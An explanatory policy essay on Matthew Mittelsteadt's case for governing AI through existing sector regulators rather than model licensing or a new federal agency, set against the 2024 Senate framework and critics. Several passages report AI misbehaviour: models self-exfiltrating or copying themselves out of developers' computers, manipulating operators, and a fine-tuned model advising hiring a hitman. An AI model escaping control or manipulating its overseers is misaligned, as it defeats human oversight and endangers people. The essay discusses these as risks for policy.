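# Matthew Mittelsteadt's case for light-touch AI governance over licensing and a new federal agency

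## Mittelsteadt's work and the proposals he argues against

Matthew Mittelsteadt is an American technology policy researcher who argues that the United States should govern artificial intelligence mainly through its existing laws and regulators. He thinks the law should forbid harmful acts, such as fraud, whatever tool the offender uses, and that Congress should give existing agencies the staff and technical skill to enforce it. He opposes a general licence for AI models and a new federal agency to issue one. His approach is light-touch because developers would not need permission to train or release a model, though many laws would still apply.

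Mittelsteadt wrote most of this work between 2023 and 2025, while policymakers in Washington were debating what to do about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license such models. In April 2024, four senators published a plan for federal oversight of the largest models. Much of Mittelsteadt's case makes sense only as a response to such proposals.

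### Career and writings

Mittelsteadt has a bachelor's degree in economics and Russian studies from St. Olaf College, a master's in public administration from Syracuse University and another in cybersecurity from New York University, according to the Cato Institute's *Matt Mittelsteadt*, which also lists an earlier job in healthcare IT. He then held a fellowship at the Institute of Security, Policy, and Law, where, according to the Fraser Institute's *Matthew Mittelsteadt*, he wrote on judicial policy for AI and on arms control.

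He next worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, in a programme called AI and Progress. According to the Fraser Institute, he directed the programme. The Mercatus Center's *Matt Mittelsteadt* lists his subjects as the design of AI regulation, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and the supply of AI talent. In early 2025 he moved to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, which announced his arrival in *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025), dated 20 February. By early 2026 Cato was listing him as a former fellow, so descriptions of him as a Cato scholar are out of date. Neither institute names a later post.

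Alongside these jobs he edited and wrote for a newsletter on AI policy. In *Digital Spirits*, by Mittelsteadt, Petitt and colleagues, his posts on bills and trade policy sit next to other people's pieces on diabetes care and on Russian disinformation in Ukraine. He used it in November 2024 to attack heavy tariffs and export controls as a danger to America's lead in AI. His main texts on domestic governance, roughly in order, are these:

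- *Comments Urging a Sectoral Approach to AI Accountability*, a public comment for federal officials, with a companion on competition in AI and cloud services. Both make the case for overseeing AI field by field.
- *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, another public comment, on the government's own readiness.
- *Critical Risks*, a policy brief that treats critical infrastructure policy as the place for targeted AI rules.
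- *Thoughts on the Senate Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*, his newsletter response to the four senators.
- *Lost in (Machine) Translation*, a case study of AI inside government. His thesis is that rules imposed from the top down constrain the management of risk.
- *Congress's AI Bills* (October 2024), on what the country would gain from legislation for an AI Safety Institute.
- *Shaping the AI Revolution*, his broadest programme, written for federal leaders in 2024. It joins safety and strong institutions to rapid diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into wide everyday use.
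- *A Regulatory Warning from Vice President Vance* (February 2025), in which he denied that the new administration's approach was purely hands-off.
- *The Safety Risks of the Coming AI Regulatory Patchwork* (June 2025), against a spread of differing state AI laws.
- *The AI Action Plan: Taking AI Innovation Seriously* (July 2025), on the Trump administration's national AI strategy.

In August 2025, Mittelsteadt discussed the Action Plan with his colleague Jennifer Huddleston on the Cato Podcast episode *From Risk to Innovation*.

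### The terms of the dispute

In this debate, licensing means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model. Radio stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission before using the airwaves, and nuclear reactors also need government licences. These licences come with rules, and the government can revoke them.

Pre-release certification requires a developer to show that a model meets a safety standard before deploying it. Aircraft manufacturers must similarly show that a new airliner design is airworthy before airlines can carry passengers in it. In practice, licensing and certification often merge. A government does both when it grants permission only to models that pass a test, as the senators proposed in 2024.

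A separate question is whether AI rules should be horizontal or sectoral. Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to AI, whatever its use. European privacy law works this way, with the same data protection regulation covering banks, hospitals and dating sites. Sectoral regulation leaves each use of AI to the regulator and laws that already cover the field. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, gave Congress two examples, according to a January 2026 report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said companies that build AI diagnostics should stay under the Food and Drug Administration, and companies that build drones under the Federal Aviation Administration.

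These two questions are easy to confuse. A sector regulator can issue licences, as the nuclear regulator does, so someone can oppose licensing AI models in general and still want strict prior approval for a reactor that uses AI.

### Altman's licensing agency

Altman made his proposal on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened the hearing with a recording of a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written, SecurityWeek reported. Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems and disclose known risks before release.

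Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana then asked the witnesses what they would do. Altman said he would first create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also withdraw a licence and make developers comply with safety standards. He mentioned models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" (copy themselves and escape their developer's control) as something those standards should prevent.

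Under this proposal, what a model can do determines whether the rules apply. That is the right criterion if the worry is a dangerous capability, but it is an awkward legal test because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Altman's answer to Kennedy did not specify how capability would be measured.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed a licensing structure similar to Altman's within days, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Two senators, Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission whose remit would include AI. But nine days after testifying, Altman spoke out against the European Union's pending AI Act, a horizontal law, and warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply. Brookings warned that licences favour companies that already hold them, a drawback that any supporter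 of Altman's plan has to address. A newcomer has to win over the licensing authority before it can compete for customers, and established companies may like the idea for that reason. The warning carries some weight because the commentary favoured a new regulator for AI.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China in May 2025, Altman and other executives pressed lawmakers for a hands-off approach. Tech Policy Press called this "a notable shift in posture", and Fortune (2025) contrasted the testimony with Altman's request two years earlier. OpenAI has since moved partway back toward his earlier position. In its blueprint for federal legislation, the company asks for a national framework to address the gravest risks of advanced models, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and lists independent oversight among its principles.

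### The Senate framework of 2024

Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, published their framework on 16 April 2024, according to King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). They sent it as a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and invited comments until 17 May. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It applied only to models "that are still yet to be developed" (Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*), so no model then on the market would have needed a licence.

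Altman had spoken of capabilities, but the senators set a numerical threshold. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and it is either broadly capable or meant for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI and expected to revise it regularly. The rule is workable because a developer can count operations in advance, but the count is only a proxy for danger.

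Oversight would have covered the sale of computing power, the development of a model and its release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and vet their buyers, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model against theft and leaks. Before release, it would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a licence. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release, in which anyone can download and modify it, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form.

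On the question of a new agency the senators were less committed than their critics might suggest. They offered four homes for these powers:

- a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, on the pattern of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks;
- the Department of Commerce, which already houses the federal standards institute and the export control bureau;
- the Department of Energy, with its national laboratories and its long experience of classified work;
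- a new agency, on the ground that frontier models pose risks that fit no existing agency's jurisdiction.

An objection to a new regulator therefore applies to only one of the four options, and opposing the licence itself takes a separate argument.

The framework became a bill in December 2024, with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as a fifth sponsor. The senators chose the Commerce Department to house a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which a Senate-confirmed official would have led. They also added radiological threats to the list. The text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) kept the 10^26 training threshold and added a threshold for data centres of 10^20 operations per second. A data centre of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to reach the training threshold.

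The Office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it on its own model and send in the results. The Office could then open a review, with 90 days to complete it, and judge the results against a standard rubric. The evaluation measured what the model added to baseline risk, meaning what a person could do towards such a threat without a frontier model. If the Office found that the safeguards fell short, it could prohibit deployment. It had to explain the decision, and the developer could ask for a second review.

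The December bill was softer than the April framework, which had made a licence a condition of release. According to the summary in Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the bill presumed approval. The Office could still block a model, but it had to find grounds to do so.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024) records the bill's introduction on 19 December 2024. Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an unofficial tracker, shows its referral to the Commerce Committee the same day and no action afterwards. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. With so little time left, its failure is poor evidence of what senators thought of the idea.

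The idea still has supporters. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a mandatory federal review of every frontier model before release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. That practice is close to licensing, though there is no licensing law. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but ARI argues that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

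### Permissionless innovation

The opposite starting point is permissionless innovation, under which people may build and sell new technology without prior approval and the law deals with harms as they appear. Its best-known advocate in technology policy is Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. He previously worked at both Mercatus and Cato, according to Improve the News Foundation. Thierer contrasts the principle with a precautionary default, under which the innovator must first show that a product is safe. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes the principle as letting experimentation proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted law to handle specific abuses.

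Thierer, Castillo and Russell applied the principle to AI well before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, they responded to calls for precautionary rules, which were based on fears about jobs, inequality and physical harm. They urged "prudence, patience" and continued freedom to experiment. The Mercatus Center has adopted the idea as its institutional position, stating in *Technology and Innovation* that new technology "should generally be permitted" by default.

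This principle conflicts with the Senate framework over Thierer's exception, which allows holding a technology back only when a threat is concrete and near. The four senators were writing rules for models that nobody had yet built. Supporters of precaution will reply that by the time such a threat is concrete, it may be too late for a rule that applies before release.

Mittelsteadt has worked at two of the same institutions as Thierer and shares his distrust of prior approval, but the slogan "permissionless innovation" belongs to Thierer and Mercatus. Mittelsteadt uses other words in his own titles and subtitles, including "sectoral", "targeted" and "diffusion". He also wants more capable public agencies, which permissionless innovation does not by itself require.

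## Existing law, sector regulators and abler agencies

Mittelsteadt's programme starts with doubts about the word "AI". In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked for comments on the cloud computing business, including some questions about AI. In *Comments Urging a Sectoral Approach to AI and Cloud Services Competition* (2023), Mittelsteadt and Brent Skorup, then a senior research fellow at Mercatus, told the FTC to examine particular uses of AI, "not AI generally".

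One of their reasons was that the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. They cited a 2008 magazine article that counted Roomba vacuum cleaners, the Windows Vista operating system, Mars rovers and Marriott's booking software as AI. Most technologists would no longer use the term for any of these, and the two authors doubted people would still use it for ChatGPT in ten years. A law about "AI" would therefore cause endless disputes over what it covers.

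The worry has some basis. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, report that a New York City task force on automated decisions fractured largely because its members could not agree on which systems counted. But lawmakers can work around a vague term. Congress wrote a legal definition of AI in 2020, as Mittelsteadt notes in *Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction for Policymakers* (revised 2024). The senators' computing threshold also depends much less on what people call AI.

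Their other argument is better, because it would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition. The same flaw matters more in some uses than in others. Racial bias is a critical problem in the facial recognition that airport screeners use but irrelevant in software that balances the load on a power grid. A single rule on bias would be either too weak for the airport or pointless for the grid. Sector regulators can examine the airport system closely and leave makers of robot vacuum cleaners, in the comment's phrase, "significant freedom to iterate and improve".

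### Conduct, engineering and agile agencies

Mittelsteadt turned this approach into a programme for the federal government in *Shaping the AI Revolution* (October 2024), which grew out of a collaboration with his Mercatus colleague Dean Ball. The paper has four principles and eleven policy options. One principle, that policy should help AI spread, underlies his case against certification. The other three concern what the law should forbid and what agencies need to enforce it.

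Mittelsteadt prefers rules about conduct partly because they last. He argues that fraud, theft and assault have been crimes for centuries, while rules about a particular technology soon go out of date. If a swindler uses a cloned voice to persuade someone's grandmother to wire money, prosecutors can charge the swindler with fraud under a conduct rule, just as they could if an actor had imitated the voice. Nobody has to rewrite the law when a better voice generator comes out. But prosecutors can act only after the money has gone, and only if someone can find the swindler.

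Legislators do not always keep to this distinction. The law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks federal AI bills, lists an AI Fraud Accountability Act that would prohibit digital impersonation using computer-generated means. The bill targets an act, but only when the offender uses a certain kind of tool.

Mittelsteadt also wants officials to look for an engineering fix before they write a rule. If they still need the rule, he says they should check that the agency has the tools to enforce it. A fraud law does little good if investigators cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one. He therefore asks for federal research money and prize contests for forensic tools that detect generated content or trace a modified model back to the one it came from.

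By agility he means the ability to respond to problems that nobody predicted. Agencies need money, staff and equipment for this, and internal rules that let them change course. He would not have the government place too much weight on any one risk without ample evidence. His requests include:

- more staff for the National Vulnerability Database, the catalogue of known software flaws at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had a growing backlog;
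- staff and automated tools for the federal cybersecurity agency, so that it can track which open-source components so much other software depends on;
- money for a scholarship that Congress had authorized but not funded, which would pay for an AI education in exchange for government service;
- regular, funded surveys of how widely people and businesses use AI;
- authority from Congress for NIST's AI Safety Institute to study particular problems, such as AI-related cyberattacks or market instability.

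Mittelsteadt's proposals would therefore expand the government in places. He describes most of these changes as "programmatic tune-ups", which is fair for each one on its own. But he does not estimate their total cost, so readers cannot compare it with the cost of the new agency he opposes.

### From old statutes to a regulatory map

The programme depends on each agency first reviewing its statutes and publishing a statement of how they apply to AI. Mittelsteadt's model is a 2024 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on robocalls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. The ruling made the rules clear to callers without new legislation from Congress.

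Mittelsteadt calls the act technology-agnostic, but Congress had put the word "artificial" into it in 1991, which made it easy for the commission to apply to AI. Few old statutes will fit AI so well. Mittelsteadt also cautions that agencies should clarify what a statute covers without extending it beyond its intended reach.

An agency such as the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, would then combine the answers into a regulatory map. The map would match each agency's powers with current and likely uses of AI. Congress would get a report on the gaps, overlaps and contradictions. The Commerce Department would publish the map as a tool, so that a small company or a group of open-source programmers could look up who regulates them without hiring a lawyer.

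Where an old law does not suit AI, the agency would recommend a change and Congress would decide. Mittelsteadt's model for this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By autumn 2024 it had approved more than 900 medical devices that include AI, all under the same law as other devices. But the FDA approved each device once, in a fixed form, while machine-learning software changes over time. In 2019 the FDA proposed a more flexible process that would allow updates while still checking safety. Device makers still need permission before selling, so Mittelsteadt's leading example of sector regulation includes a strict form of prior approval.

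Mittelsteadt concedes that when a president last ordered agencies to produce AI plans identifying their regulatory powers, only 12 percent complied. He blames the timing, since President Trump signed the order weeks before leaving office, and the order's failure to make anyone responsible for carrying it out.

The figure comes from Lawrence and colleagues, who searched for plans from 41 agencies in late 2022 and found five. The duty to write them came from a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, as the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) confirms, not from the December 2020 order that Mittelsteadt names. Timing may still have contributed to the low number. OMB sent out its instructions about 16 months late, two weeks after the 2020 election, and the plans came due under a new president.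 But Lawrence and colleagues blame vague mandates and a lack of expertise, leadership and staff more than timing.

Their explanation supports his demand for more capable agencies. It also suggests the map will be hard to complete, because it depends on those same agencies doing a task that most of them have already failed. Even the five plans varied widely. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, listed ten regulatory barriers and 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly.

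Mittelsteadt's remedy is to have one office coordinate the effort and make each agency's chief AI officer responsible. If that fails, he wants Congress to require the work by law, since he thinks statutes have had more effect than executive orders. As evidence, he says agencies made progress on listing their own uses of AI after Congress made the lists compulsory. But Lawrence and colleagues found that the government missed all four deadlines set by the AI in Government Act of 2020.

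Groups with different politics want something like this map. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, complained in 2024 that nobody had fully surveyed the government's existing powers over AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which thinks existing law already deals with most harms from AI, asked OMB to coordinate guidance on how the statutes apply.

Software could now do some of the reading needed to map agencies' existing powers. A project described in the Yale Journal on Regulation used AI to classify the links between federal regulations and the statutes behind them. Its database holds more than 56,000 delegations of power to agencies, and 37 percent of them are general, meaning broad or vague. Even when software finds a vague grant of power, lawyers will still argue about whether it covers a given use of AI.

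### Translation inside government

Mittelsteadt also distrusts uniform rules for the government's own use of AI. *Lost in (Machine) Translation* (2024) criticizes OMB guidelines from that spring, which gave most agencies with AI systems 15 new requirements. The guidelines covered live machine translation when no competent interpreter was present and the conversation directly informed an agency's decision. Even after a system was approved, an interpreter had to keep monitoring it.

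He argues that such rules do not account for the harm of having no translation. After Hurricane María struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the federal emergency agency had too few Spanish speakers. The US Commission on Civil Rights later found that Spanish-speaking Puerto Ricans had received disproportionately less help than English speakers on the mainland. An imperfect translation might have been much better than none. He adds that the federal office that runs workers' compensation regularly deals with speakers of nine languages but had a website only in English.

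Mittelsteadt would have OMB write fewer rules for agencies and help them manage risk. It would offer voluntary guides, share what has worked elsewhere and require each agency to have an AI officer. People closer to the work would decide, for example, how much checking a translation needs.

A commentary in FedScoop, by someone who has worked with federal agencies, supports Mittelsteadt's main point that some agencies are choosing between unevaluated machine translation and nothing. But the commentator also expects some agencies to test their tools thoroughly and others hardly at all, even with guidance from the Justice Department. This unevenness results from leaving the decision to each agency, and Mittelsteadt accepts that there will be "inevitable missteps".

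According to Mondaq, health regulators' rules require human review of machine translations when accuracy is essential or the language is complex or technical. In 2024 the regulators declined to require it for every machine translation. Mittelsteadt expects a sector regulator to make this kind of distinction. The rules are not especially light, though, since many healthcare documents will need a human reviewer.

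### One model in three products

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, and three companies build products on it. One makes software that reads X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report. Another makes sales calls in a synthetic voice. The third makes a robot vacuum cleaner that takes spoken instructions.

The X-ray software is a medical device, so its maker must satisfy the FDA before selling it. The agency judges the whole product for that one purpose. If the developer later changes the underlying model, the device maker may have to go back to the FDA. The 2019 proposal addressed this difficulty.

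The FCC's rules apply to the caller, who generally needs the consent of the people being called, and nobody approves the calling software in advance. If the calls are fraudulent, the FTC and prosecutors can also act.

The vacuum cleaner needs no approval for its AI either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if the battery catches fire, and the FTC can act if the maker lies about what happens to the camera's pictures. An injured owner can sue. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) points out that tort and product liability law apply to AI products.

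A general licence for the model would add little to this. Testing whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks would not show whether the software can spot a fracture, and it would be excessive for a vacuum cleaner. Mittelsteadt's division of labour works well for ordinary products.

Now suppose the developer updates the model, and it starts to drop the word "not". Some X-ray reports describe fractures that patients do not have. The sales system calls people who asked it not to. The vacuum cleaner goes into rooms that its owner told it to avoid. Each regulator might notice an odd product, but none supervises the developer, and nobody is responsible for connecting the three complaints. MacCarthy observed in 2023 that federal agencies typically do not regulate companies that provide general-purpose AI.

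### Expertise and the gaps between regulators

The Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, took up this problem in its report on AI accountability. *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reports that commenters wanted new accountability measures to suit the sector in which a system operates. NTIA endorsed both sectoral rules and "cross-sectoral horizontal capacity", meaning staff and functions that serve every field. Its fact sheet suggests registries of high-risk uses, AI incidents and audits, along with oversight of evaluation and certification where needed. An incident registry would let someone see the three complaints about the missing "not" in one place.

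Expertise is also scarce. NTIA reported that too few people could evaluate AI systems. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2020 about 60 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry and fewer than 2 percent into government. If every sector regulator needs its own specialists, the regulators will compete for very few people. MacCarthy says the usual argument for a separate AI agency is that it would hold technical knowledge that specialized agencies could draw on.

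Mittelsteadt answers that technical experts at the centre miss problems in fields they do not know. His example is the image generators of 2022, which developers had trained on artists' work, often without consent. Late that year, an interviewer found that a member of the national task force on AI research resources had not heard of the issue. Mittelsteadt presents the member as part of the country's top advisory panel on AI policy, which consisted almost entirely of computer scientists. His *AI Policy Guide* argues that policymakers can understand the full range of AI issues only through "application- and sector-specific knowledge". He would therefore teach officials in every field enough about AI to question an engineer. They should know how a neural network works but would not need to code one.

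A single interview is weak evidence, and the story also counts against his argument. The computer scientists did not know the arts, but by his own account copyright and media officials were caught off guard too, because they had not followed the technology. Spreading authority across more agencies does not fix that unless the training and hiring happen.

Mittelsteadt is closer to NTIA on the gaps between regulators than his hostility to horizontal rules suggests. Under his proposals, OMB would coordinate the agencies, the map would cover the whole government, and NIST's institute would study problems wherever they arose. He even lists a dedicated AI agency as an open question in his introduction for policymakers, and asks what problems it would solve. The main difference is that NTIA suggested permanent registries and oversight of certification, while he proposed studies as the need arose.

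This leaves a gap in his plan. The map would reveal a use of AI that no agency covers, but not the faulty update, because all three products already have a regulator. NIST's institute could investigate, but only if someone had noticed the pattern. An incident registry would fill much of the gap. It requires no licence and is consistent with his call for better measurement, so he could adopt it without giving up anything important.

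The same worry has come up in Britain, which also relies on sector regulators. Howse (2026) reported in *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model* that Bill Gates wants national bodies to set AI priorities across government, because individual regulators may not account for risks that span several sectors. Britain had recently moved its AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

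### The agencies since 2024

Congress did not give NIST's institute the security that Mittelsteadt wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* compares two 2024 bills that would have written the institute into law. Neither passed before that Congress ended. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it within NIST. It exists at the department's discretion, which is a weakness in Mittelsteadt's programme because the programme relies on it for facts.

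Other agencies did get new work on AI, but its purpose differed from that of Mittelsteadt's map. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, the order led to a litigation task force at the Justice Department, a Commerce Department evaluation of state laws, an FCC proceeding on reporting standards for AI and an FTC policy statement.

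The most forceful use of existing law came on 12 June 2026, when the administration used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of its newest models, Fable 5. The administration was worried about the new models' hacking abilities. The Institute for Law & AI says that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. The institute calls the result "a de facto licensing regime" and wants Congress to replace it with a proper framework.

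Officials needed no new agency or licensing statute for this. They applied existing export control law to a model rather than to anyone's conduct. Mittelsteadt had hoped that existing law would give companies clear notice of the rules, as the robocall ruling did. Export control gave the government a quick way to stop a model, but it gave developers no published standard to meet in advance.

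## The case for licensing and a dedicated regulator, and his answer

Supporters of licensing can accept that fraud law deals well enough with voice-cloning scams, but they worry about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage. If someone makes a pathogen with a model's help and releases it, a conviction will not stop the epidemic. They conclude that the law has to apply before dangerous people can get the model.

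A commentary in Lawfare compares this with aviation, where the government approves an aircraft's design and also regulates who may fly it and how it is maintained. It calls for rules at each stage for AI too, and suggests that access to systems that could identify novel pathogens might be limited to vetted researchers. Licensing in this form would add to Mittelsteadt's sectoral rules without replacing them.

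ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes an American regulator that would license frontier developers in three tiers. The regulator would also ban some capabilities, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, thinks even a check before release may come too late. *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which it sent to Senator Romney's office in May 2024, welcomed the senators' framework and asked them to widen it. The senators had concentrated on people misusing models. MIRI was also worried about models that act harmfully when the user means well, for example by manipulating their operators or copying themselves out of the developer's computers. A model could do this during training or internal testing, so MIRI wanted evaluations during development as well as before release. It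 also wanted outside audits, because AI labs "should not be responsible for grading their own homework".

One of MIRI's technical points is a good argument for a regulator, though MIRI did not argue for a licence by name. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25, which is well below the senators' threshold. Somebody would have to keep lowering the threshold, and Congress is unlikely to do that every eight months.

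### General-purpose models and ordinary law

Gillian Hadfield (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, makes the legal case in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. She does not believe that "normal legal methods" will be enough to regulate AI if it develops as its builders expect. She thinks sectoral regulation suited the AI of ten years ago, when a typical system did one job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, and an identifiable business was responsible for it.

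General-purpose models have no such fixed job. Hadfield points out that governments regulate electricity directly, as well as the appliances that run on it. Nobody can fully explain how these models work. She cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code, and it then wrote insecure code but also advised hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. A regulator of programming tools would have had no reason to test for that. Outsiders also cannot buy the most advanced models and take them apart, as they can with a car.

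Hadfield proposes registration, an idea she first put forward in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet a safety standard. Business customers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, so the government would not have to do all the policing. The registry's staff would learn about the technology and could form the core of a new agency if there were later evidence that one was needed.

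Registration is lighter than licensing, but the government could quickly halt the use of a model by suspending its registration. How much registration differs from licensing would depend on the permitted grounds for suspension. Registration would also help with a problem that Mittelsteadt's regulatory map leaves open. If one faulty update to a model caused trouble in medical software, sales calls and vacuum cleaners, an office would at least know something about that model.

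One can also support a new agency but reject licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive but recommends a dedicated regulator to write and enforce AI standards.

### Who pays for a disaster

The economic argument for acting early is that developers would not pay for all the damage a catastrophe caused. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people its product harms. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes, and competition encourages it to hurry.

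New York's RAISE Act shows the gap between penalties and potential losses. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes the version that had passed the legislature by June 2025. It required safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The state could sue a developer for $10 million to $30 million, at most 3 percent of the $1 billion threshold. Victims could still bring ordinary lawsuits, but the penalty alone would not make a developer treat the public's losses as its own. The Act's main value is that its duties apply before anything goes wrong.

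Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, defended that bill and a similar one in California, SB 1047, against Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who accept that AI could cause large disasters but opposed these bills. They complained of vague terms, overstretched enforcers and burdens on small companies. Salib replied that such complaints apply to almost any law. Both bills covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training, and both let the companies choose their own safeguards.

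Salib was replying to Ball, who collaborated on Mittelsteadt's 2024 programme, and not to Mittelsteadt. He was not defending licences, which neither bill required. His reply is still relevant because it describes a law against catastrophe that is about as light as Mittelsteadt could ask for. The complaint about overstretched enforcers also applies to Mittelsteadt's own plan, which depends on agencies that lack technical staff. Salib thought that waiting for Congress was a mistake, and so far he has been right. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, while the most developed federal bill was still a discussion draft in the summer of 2026.

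### Why Mittelsteadt rejects certification

Mittelsteadt answers in a short passage of *Shaping the AI Revolution*. Some people, he writes, want developers to make sure that models are "certified free of risk before deployment". He calls this impossible because laboratory tests have limits. A developer might test a model for months, but millions of customers will then use it in ways no tester thought of.

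He thinks society discovers a technology's faults through this wide use. Customers run into problems, developers fix them, and agencies learn which ones need a rule. Certification would slow this learning by delaying release. He also expects it to deter the investment and experiments that would make AI safer and more productive, though he does not estimate by how much.

Mittelsteadt and Hadfield both use electricity as an example. Edison's first bulbs of 1879 lasted from a few hours to a few days, and physicists would not discover the electron for nearly two decades. By 1930 most American homes and factories had electric power. If Edison had needed to prove that electricity was safe, he might have waited a long time. But a faulty wire burned down one house, or at worst a neighbourhood, and people could then write a better wiring code. Learning from use works when each mistake is small enough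 to learn from, and a supporter of licensing would say that an engineered epidemic is too large for that.

The passage also argues against a stricter rule than the senators proposed. Mittelsteadt's source for the proposal is a February 2024 essay by Ball on California's bill. The test in the senators' December 2024 bill was how much a model added to baseline risk, and nobody had to prove that the model was free of risk. His point about impossible certificates therefore does not apply to that test. His concerns about delay and investment are still relevant, since a review could last 90 days.

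*Shaping the AI Revolution* does not mention licences for models or a new AI agency. Mittelsteadt's opposition to both is an inference from his case against certification, his preference for rules about conduct, and his advice to choose "programmatic tune-ups" over "flashy new initiatives". He followed the Senate's work closely in 2024, and Digital Spirits lists his *Quick Takes on Senate Bills on the Move* from August of that year.

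Senator Maria Cantwell's bill for an AI Safety Institute was much closer to what Mittelsteadt wanted than licensing was. The institute would do research and build facilities for testing AI. Encode, an advocacy group, called the bill a promising first step but objected that the institute could not turn its research into binding standards. That would matter less to Mittelsteadt, who wanted the institute to carry out surveys and studies.

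His answer to attacks that punishment cannot undo is to make society harder to hurt. He wants faster cataloguing of software flaws and a shorter list of critical infrastructure. He notes that current policy treats more than half of the American economy as critical, including casinos and zoos, so the government risks spreading its protection too thin. Stronger defences help whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign or stolen one that no American licence would stop. But none of his eleven policy options covers biological weapons, where acting too late could do the most harm.

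### What a test can tell before release

Much of the dispute is about how much anyone can learn about a model before the public uses it. MIRI concedes a good deal to Mittelsteadt here. It wrote in its letter that scientists do not know how to measure whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. Two years later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticized a proposed federal framework for relying on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist.

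Even so, testing can reveal dangers without wide use. The researchers in Hadfield's example found by experiment that training a model on insecure code could lead it to recommend a hitman.

OpenAI held the model back without a licensing law, and Mittelsteadt's supporters could cite this in his favor. But OpenAI chose to do so, and a competitor with the same results and less money might have released its model.

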